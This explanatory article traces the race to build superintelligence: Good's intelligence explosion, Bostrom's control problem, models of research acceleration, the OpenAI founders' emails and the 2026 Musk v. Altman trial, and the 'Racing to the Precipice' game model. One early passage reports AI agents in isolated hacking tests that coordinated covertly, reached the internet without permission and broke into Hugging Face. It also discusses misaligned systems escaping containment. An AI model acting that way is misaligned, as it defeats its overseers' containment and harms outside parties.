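# The race to build superintelligence first: what AI company founders argued and why critics call it dangerous

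## What it means to race for superintelligence

The race for superintelligence is a competition to be the first to build artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. The competitors are a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and, behind them, the United States and China. Nobody has built one yet. Since 2010, the founders of several of these companies have described superintelligence as both a source of enormous power and a serious danger. They have used the danger to justify going ahead, arguing that superintelligence is coming anyway and that someone worse would otherwise build it first. Critics of this "race argument" answer that the race may itself produce a system that nobody controls, or a winner whom nobody can hold to account.

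Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, lies between today's AI and superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or field mice. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved earlier, and many researchers now expect AGI within a decade. A few maintain that it already exists.

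### From Good's machine to Bostrom's book

The idea of superintelligence is older than any of the companies trying to build it. In 1951, Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Muehlhauser (2012) places this remark near the start of his timeline of the subject in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, described how machines could get so far ahead. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave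 human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) quotes in full. Yet his paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but the urgency of that opening has conflicted with his condition about control in the debate ever since.

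Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, developed Good's few pages into a systematic argument. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". According to the Oxford Martin School's page on his book, the fate of humans would come to depend on what the superintelligence did, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Unlike the gorillas, humans have the advantage of making the first move, and they can choose the conditions under which the machine is created.

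Bostrom's later paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes two problems that are often confused in public debate. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people whom such systems empower to use them for the common good. Solving the control problem could make the political problem much worse, for example if a dictator had a perfectly obedient superintelligence.

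Most researchers now use the term alignment for making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, describes one way this might happen. In its account, as people take less part in AI research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and lose the expertise to do so. A misaligned system could then corrupt the development of its successors or escape the environment meant to contain it. An escape of this kind happened on a small scale at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation on tests of hacking skill coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission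 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### How a small lead could become a large one

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that can do AI research, and companies now have machines that do some of it. Anthropic reports that by August 2026, AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% months earlier. Chan and colleagues treat this as one of several signs that AI systems may soon do most AI research.

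In the loop they describe, better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces even better AI systems. They concentrate on software because a company can use an improved program almost at once, while improved chips require years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, the chips available to one frontier company (a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached) could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

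Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so a growing workforce does not guarantee faster progress. Chan and colleagues express the balance between these two forces as a single quantity, the returns to research effort, or *r*, for the period after AI has taken over all AI research:

- if *r* is below 1, progress fades over time;
- if *r* equals 1, progress continues at the same rate;
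- if *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there.

The central estimates of *r* they rely on, from historical data on three subfields of AI, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But the data are thin, and several things could slow progress. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and large training runs can take three months or more. Computing power may be the scarcest input. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. A Google DeepMind report, quoted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), called the accelerating loop only "plausible".

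Faster research can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two companies are six months apart. At a steady pace, the follower is always six months of work behind. But if the leader's research speeds up tenfold, and the follower's does the same six months later, the leader makes five years of progress at the old pace during those six months. The gap on the calendar is still six months, but unless the follower can copy or steal the results, it faces a much stronger opponent than that gap suggests.

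A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Bostrom popularized the term in the debate, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses "dominance doctrine" to mean the belief that the first actor to develop superintelligence will gain such an advantage. The lead required depends on the rivals. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require more than the power to destroy, since the holder must also be safe from attack.

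Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, illustrates the idea with the Gulf War of 1991 in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had dug in, but the coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 troops. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to an American lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and he expects superintelligence to bring decades of such progress quickly. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise the possibility in *Against racing to AGI* that a decisive advantage over a nuclear power requires a lead big enough to undermine its deterrent.

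Whether the leader in AI gains a decisive advantage depends more on how fast the technology improves than on the level it eventually reaches. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget would produce only a modest share of world output even if its productivity rose ten-thousandfold. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but he saw little reason to think AI exceptional without such a jump. Frontier companies have since grown larger than the team in his example. Chan and colleagues estimate that these companies' spending is a larger share of American GDP than that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

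### Arms races, finishing lines and the security dilemma

In international relations, an arms race is a competition between states to have superior armed forces. It has no finishing line, because each side aims to stay ahead of the other and every new weapon raises the level a rival must beat. Britain and Germany ran such a race at sea from 1897 until the First World War broke out in 1914. British alarm at the growth of the German navy led to a costly contest to build Dreadnought-class battleships. After the war, the victors began another naval race among themselves, which the Washington Naval Treaty halted for a time.

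The race argument treats superintelligence as a finish line, where whoever arrives first gains a decisive strategic advantage and the contest ends. If no such advantage exists, AI looks more like the battleship race. One side is some months ahead, the other catches up, and both keep spending.

The size of a developer's lead also affects which safety measures it can take without falling behind. Bostrom imagines a control method that would take six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI is ready. A developer far ahead could take the six months, but in a close race the delay may hand the lead to a less careful competitor. Any safety measure that makes the AI slower or weaker poses the same problem.

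The security dilemma explains why states may enter a race that none of them wants. It arises when one side's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind, even if nobody has aggressive aims. A government that starts a superintelligence programme as insurance cannot easily prove that it is only insurance, and its neighbour sees a possible bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues fear that the mere possibility of world domination through superintelligence could set off an intense security dilemma. Counting planes and missiles helped governments manage earlier races, but tests of AI capability are imprecise and often misleading, so two governments may reach quite different conclusions about who is ahead.

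The phrase "AI arms race" also refers to a separate competition in military AI, particularly in autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without human intervention. The AI scientist Steve Omohundro warned in 2014 that a race in autonomous weapons was already under way. These weapons use narrow AI, which works only within specific domains, so a state could lead the world in them without coming close to superintelligence.

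### The race argument in five steps

Founders and officials have put the race argument in many ways, often leaving parts of it unspoken. In full it runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence will give vast power.
2. Someone will build it soon.
3. Whoever builds it first will control it.
4. A rival would use it worse than we would.
5. So we should be first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are among those who dispute step 1, the claim about vast power, because they doubt that anyone will gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think AI may advance without any single leap that decides the race, and that catching up may be easier than pushing the frontier forward.

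Critics dispute step 2, the claim that someone will build superintelligence soon, for very different reasons. Some think the technology is decades off. Others accept that it may be close but argue that no one has to build it and that companies and governments could agree to wait. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

Step 3 assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will control it. The warning about loss of control applies here, because a developer that has not solved alignment may win the race and still be unable to control what it has built. Good's condition that the machine be docile also applies to this step.

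Critics of concentrated power challenge step 4, the comparison with a worse rival, by asking what would restrain the better party once it had won. Chan and colleagues observe that states, companies and the parts of a government can check one another only while none is vastly cleverer and more effective than the rest.

Someone could also accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion that "we" should be first. Trying to win may provoke the rival, make war more likely, or fail, since at most one party can come first. People who object on these grounds usually prefer an agreement to slow down or stop.

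### Companies and countries

In the race argument, "we" sometimes means a company and sometimes a country. OpenAI's founders feared a rival developer when they exchanged emails about Google's DeepMind. In the race between the United States and China, the feared rival is a government. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had this race in mind in 2024 when it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. So did President Trump when he proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

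When one American company overtakes another, the distance between the United States and China may barely change. Congress could ease the pressure among American developers by slowing them all at once, but slowing Chinese developers would require an agreement with China. Company heads nonetheless appeal to the race between countries when they discuss rules for their own industry. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the need for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

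The premises mean different things depending on who is racing. In a race between companies, the claim that a rival would use superintelligence worse is a judgement about the character and incentives of a few executives, most of whom know one another, while in a race between countries it is a judgement about political systems. The question of control also changes, because a company that built superintelligence first might be able to control it and still have to hand it over to its own government.

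## 2010 to 2018: DeepMind, OpenAI and the fear of who would control AI

The first rival that OpenAI's founders feared was Google, which owned DeepMind, then the most admired AI laboratory in the world. Sam Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI in 2015 so that someone other than Google might build AGI first. Two years later, the founders were arguing over which of them would run OpenAI. Their private emails on both matters are now public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. The lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in 2026.

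### DeepMind and the sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, a former video-game developer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They said they wanted to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. This was a claim about power, because it made intelligence the means to every other end, but they named no rival and had hardly any in 2010. Four years later, Hassabis sold the company to Google for a reported $400 million to $650 million, according to Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*. The founders asked Google for an ethics board to oversee the use of their work, so they too had thought about who would control the technology.

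Musk's alarm began with Larry Page, Google's co-founder and a close friend for years. The two argued at a party about what advanced AI would mean for people. Page looked forward to a future in which humans merged with machines and many kinds of intelligence competed. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. On the day the trial opened in April 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reported Musk's claim that Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital minds.

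Musk has also given a more ordinary reason for the end of the friendship. In a pretrial deposition quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, he said that Page stopped talking to him after OpenAI hired Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher, away from Google. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, agreed under questioning for the same case that Google had been by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015, so the fear of its lead had some basis.

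### A laboratory to rival Google

On 25 May 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Musk a short proposal, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court file. He had concluded that stopping humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not" possible, so he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which some kind of nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn start-up-like pay. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

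Altman made the race argument in a few lines, but he left gaps. He assumed that someone would build the technology and went straight to who should build it first. He gave no reason to think that Google would use AI worse than a new laboratory would, and he did not ask whether the builder could control it. He did promise to comply with and aggressively support all regulation.

A month later, Altman filled in part of the plan to keep AI out of one company's hands. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought the safest version of the future. Safety would be a "first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it was not obvious, so the plan still left the hardest decisions to a small group of Altman's choosing. He proposed himself, Musk,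 Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to all of it.

By November, the plan was for a nonprofit whose board would start with Musk, Altman and Sutskever. Its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk doubted the legal form from the start, writing in an email reprinted in OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) that a standard company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. He also told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that OpenAI should announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Musk said he would cover whatever others did not. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he invested $38 million in the first years.

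The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. Three weeks earlier, Brockman had hoped that it would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the discussion towards humanity winning. In a draft opening for the announcement, Musk wrote that the laboratory would ensure that "the power of digital intelligence is not overly concentrated". But on the morning of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join. He told Musk that DeepMind seemed to be "planning to go to war over this" and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

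### 2016: Hassabis objects, and Musk worries about DeepMind

Musk and Altman had been telling interviewers that OpenAI would share its work openly. Hassabis objected within a month. In an email on 2 January 2016, he warned Musk that open-sourcing AI was not a panacea for the safety problem. He called the approach "actually very dangerous" and said it might increase the risk to the world. He linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, and asked for counter-arguments. Earlier copies of the email had the sender's name blacked out, but the name is visible in the 2026 court document in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

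Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered the same morning. The essay's concern, as he summarized it, was that if AI improved very suddenly, which researchers call a hard takeoff, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build an unsafe one. Sutskever did not dispute this. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because "open" meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, for recruitment purposes, and Musk replied, "Yup".

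OpenAI's leaders had thus privately accepted the main point of their rival's objection while promoting openness in public. OpenAI later cited the exchange against Musk as proof that he had understood the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. But the exchange also weakens the case for openness as a remedy for concentrated power. If the laboratory was going to stop sharing its research as AGI approached, its founders would control the technology when control mattered most, and everyone else would have to trust them to share the benefits.

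Musk's worry about DeepMind grew. On 19 February 2016, he told his co-founders that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Two days later, Brockman asked him about pay offers for recruits, and Musk told him to raise them. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won, "with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

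Musk did not explain the phrase, which could mean a single AI system ruling everything or a single person controlling it. It is his description of DeepMind, from an email about salaries. In another email that year, which AIChief quotes, he called a dinner with Hassabis "extremely alarming" and complained that DeepMind was playing the Super Bowl while OpenAI was playing the Puppy Bowl. Brockman testified in 2026 that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis. "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" was the first thing he remembered Musk asking at an early dinner about AI.

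Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis at the time, dismissed most of what the emails contain about DeepMind as "absolute rubbish". In The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024), he describes himself and his colleagues as "simply scientists, figuring out intelligence", and accuses Musk and OpenAI's leaders of abusing DeepMind's openness towards them. Hassabis was not a party to the lawsuit and seems not to have answered the emails in public. His message of January 2016 warns about safety and does not suggest that he wanted to rule anything. His interest in the matter was mixed, because Google could easily have copied whatever OpenAI published, but so could anyone trying to catch up with Google.

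### 2017: who would run a for-profit OpenAI

In 2017, OpenAI's founders realized that AGI would cost far more than they had expected. Sutskever reported in June that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics chips within a month or two, and in July he estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost up to $10 billion. No nonprofit research laboratory had raised that much money. On 13 July, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that the nonprofit structure had been right at first but might no longer be.

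Fear of another country first appeared in the founders' emails a week later, as a reason to change OpenAI's corporate form. Musk forwarded a news story about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and commented, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He thought it might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and sketched three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and a government project, with two question marks for its date.

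On 11 August, an OpenAI system beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step. About six weeks of bargaining followed. Shivon Zilis, acting as a go-between, sent Musk a list of seven open questions from Brockman and Sutskever. She marked as non-negotiable their demand for an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI if OpenAI created it. They were willing to let Musk lead for two or three years if power was certain to be spread afterwards. Musk found the list "very annoying" and wrote that they should go and start a company.

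By 13 September Musk was more receptive, and he proposed a board. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. New investors and independents would bring the total to 12, or more likely 16 if the board ended up "deciding the fate of the world". He said he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". On a 16-member board, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, the minimum he said he was comfortable with.

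Under a rule in the same email, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment. Musk's four appointees could therefore have prevented the change he promised by keeping the board at seven, which would have preserved his majority indefinitely. He also wanted more than half of the shares, according to Zilis's messages. OpenAI reports him saying on one call that he did not care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

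OpenAI says Musk demanded "absolute control", which goes further than his email does. Altman addressed the difference in court testimony, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He recalled that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. The "hair-raising" moment came when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. According to Altman, Musk had not thought about it much but suggested that "maybe I should pass it to my children". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives a similar account of the talks, but both accounts come from the side that Musk was suing.

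### The warning to Musk

On 20 September 2017, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had signed. They admitted that they had been careless about what control of OpenAI would mean for the world, because it had seemed hubristic to think seriously about success. They wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want that control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the role.

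Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power over him. They disagreed, because once the company was really on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it. The company would keep the technology even if an employee resigned.

They then applied Musk's fear about DeepMind to Musk himself. "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we," they wrote. They therefore objected to any arrangement that would let Musk make himself a dictator if he wanted, since the founders could design one that ruled this out.

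Some press reports credit Musk with the first of those lines. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* presents it as something he wrote about Hassabis, alongside his remark about "one mind". But the court document in Internal Tech Emails shows that Sutskever and Brockman wrote it to Musk in 2017. They were attributing the fear to him, fairly given what he had written about DeepMind, to make a point about his own demands.

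They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, because his stated reasons for wanting the title of chief executive kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control.

Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough." He said he would give no more money until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was a fool funding their start-up for free. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. He told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and needed ten days away to think.

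Brockman's private notes from that November, which Musk's lawyers obtained before the trial, make it harder to see him and Sutskever simply as idealists resisting a would-be ruler. After a breakfast with Sutskever, he wrote that they "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose, and later, about Musk, that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him" and convert it without him. Musk's lawyers quoted these notes as evidence of concealment. OpenAI answers that Brockman and Sutskever refused Musk's terms because it would have been deceitful to commit to the nonprofit and then convert it. Brockman expected that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". That line is awkward for OpenAI, although Brockman was writing about an outcome he still hoped to avoid.

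### Musk leaves

By 31 January 2018, Musk believed that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use it as a "cash cow". He said that if OpenAI kept publishing but could not seriously compete, it might make things worse, because Google could copy its advances for free. Musk agreed that Tesla was the only path, but thought that even with Tesla, OpenAI had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google.

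OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk resigned as co-chair in February. A few days earlier, Zilis had urged him to find a way to "slow Demis down", because she otherwise saw "a very low probability of a good future". Musk doubted that he could do so in a meaningful way and suggested a phone call. In December 2018, he wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google. "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis", he added. OpenAI did change dramatically and raised billions, so his conditional forecast was never tested, but he had plainly underestimated what the others could do without him.

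### A contest for control, or an attempt to spread it

In the emails, each founder feared someone else's control and preferred a remedy that brought control closer to himself. Altman wanted someone other than Google to be first, and put himself on the governing board. Musk feared that Hassabis would win, and asked for a majority of OpenAI. Brockman and Sutskever warned Musk against dictatorship, and by November were discussing a company without him. They could all have been sincere, because the more seriously they took AGI, the more it mattered who ran the company and the harder it was to leave that job to someone else.

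Much of the same evidence also fits a more generous reading, that the founders had a theory of how to spread power. Brockman wrote in a draft answer to *Wired* in March 2016 that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. The next month, Musk wrote to his aide that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and gave this as the reason for creating OpenAI. Press statements are easy to make, but Brockman and Sutskever also told Musk privately that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves easy to fire, and they risked losing their largest donor rather than accept control by one person. Musk had given tens of millions of dollars to a nonprofit in which he owned no shares.

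Most of what these men wrote to one another is consistent with both ambition and altruism, since a person can sincerely want to prevent a dictatorship and also believe that he is the safest one to hold the power in the meantime. The institutions they designed had a more lasting weakness. Apart from the "government project" in Brockman's list, no plan gave anyone outside the founders' circle the power to overrule it. Altman's five governors would have decided what was good for the world, the nonprofit's founding directors were to elect two outsiders by majority vote, and Musk's plan let sitting directors refuse any newcomer.

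### The Charter's promise to stop competing

In his reply to Musk on 31 January 2018, Brockman began to suggest a different remedy. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he wrote. He wanted OpenAI to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan for preferring communist rule to nuclear war. He thought OpenAI's aim was safe AGI, and that it should refuse to win a "down-to-the-wire race" at the cost of everyone's lives. The founders' emails come closest to rejecting the race argument here, because Brockman preferred a rival's victory to a reckless contest.

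OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles, in April 2018. Altman had sent Musk a draft a week earlier, and Musk had replied, "Sounds fine". In the Charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development could become a competitive race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the specifics case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

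OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, whether the rival takes safety seriously enough, and how likely the rival is to succeed. The two-year figure is only an example of a trigger. The clause also doesn't settle what OpenAI should do if two such projects are close at once, or if it distrusts the leader. In 2018, DeepMind was the project most likely to be ahead, and Sutskever and Brockman had told Musk the previous autumn that they shared his fear of what Hassabis might do. Unless they had changed their minds, the promise did not cover DeepMind.

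OpenAI repeated the idea in March 2019, when it created a for-profit arm that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. It told them it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization to avoid a race, even if they received less or nothing. Altman still saw DeepMind as a competitor to match in October 2020, when he wrote that OpenAI could not "hold a candle" to it without many billions of dollars, according to Internal Tech Emails.

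OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. A defender could reply that no rival has yet met its conditions. Outsiders cannot check this, because the Charter does not require OpenAI to publish assessments of its rivals.

### What the 2026 trial added, and how it ended

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity" by turning a nonprofit into a business. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he sought $150 billion in damages, not to be paid to himself, as well as Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. OpenAI replied that he had agreed to a for-profit in 2017, had left when he could not control it, and was now using the courts to hinder a competitor.

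In October 2022, Altman defended OpenAI's structure to Musk by text message after Musk called the company's $20 billion valuation "a bait and switch". Altman agreed that it felt bad, but wrote that OpenAI had needed so much capital that it "saw no alternative" to a capped-profit company if it still wanted to "give the AGI to humanity". In February 2023, in messages that Fortune (2026) quotes from the evidence, he told Musk that OpenAI would not have happened without him and that his public attacks hurt. Musk apologized for the hurt but replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake". According to OpenAI, Musk started his own AI company, xAI, the following month.

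The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. The court could not consider harm he had suffered before the cut-off dates for his three claims, which International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original nonprofit structure, as Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, so the verdict does not support either side's account of 2017.

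Both sides described the verdict as though it had settled whether Musk's accusations were true. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, told reporters that the jury had confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at a charity's expense and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" He promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where xAI has a separate appeal about data-centre trade secrets. Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk might struggle to win his appeal because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer.

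## 2013 to 2019: The first models of a race and the first objections

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published two years before OpenAI was founded, describes a race in which every team has a reason to skimp on safety even though none wants a disaster. The short report came from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. Several later papers on AI races extend its model or dispute its assumptions.

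### How the model works

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which represents its talent, money and other resources and is set at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

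The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it.

Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory, which it values at 1 − *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. Greg Brockman was in effect asking for low enmity when he urged a "better red than dead" outlook on OpenAI in 2018. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

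The maximum capability, *µ*, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is 10, the teams are usually several points apart. Skimping on safety can gain a team at most one point, so it seldom changes the winner. If *µ* is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable and the most reckless one wins, so all of them abandon precautions.

### Two teams that know each other's strength

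Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety *s*, the trailing team has two options:

- It can stay back. The leader's AI then works with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the trailing team.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. It then wins, and its AI works with that probability, so overtaking is worth just under *s* − Δ.

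The trailing team stays back only if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ. Rearranged, this means that *es* is at most Δ, or

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by enmity, up to the maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues state this result without showing the algebra.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Letting the leader win is worth nothing to the trailing team, so it would accept almost any risk to win, and the leader has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead. If enmity is 0.25 with the same lead, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. The trailing team now values the leader's success at 0.75, so letting the leader win is worth 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The trailing team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.6 to overtake, so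 it would gain nothing by doing so.

The same team wins in both cases, and enmity changes only how dangerous the victory is. The derivation uses the trailing team's enmity, not the leader's, so a leader with no ill will toward its rival may still have to take large risks.

The teams could reach these levels gradually. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, a completely safe leader would lose to a rival whose safety was just under 0.8. The leader could retake first place by reducing its own safety slightly, the rival would respond in the same way, and this would continue until the rival's safety was zero and the leader's was 0.2. Neither team could then gain by changing its choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

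The 80% figure depends on the rule that each point of safety reduces speed by exactly one point. Nobody has measured capability and safety on a common scale, so the figure is not a forecast about AI.

### More teams, more enmity, more knowledge

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. They thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this last position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. With *µ* set to 2, the report's formulas give these chances of disaster:

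| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three settings. The report suggests building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 paper, extends the model by having competitors pledge to share extraordinary profits, which would make losing less painful.

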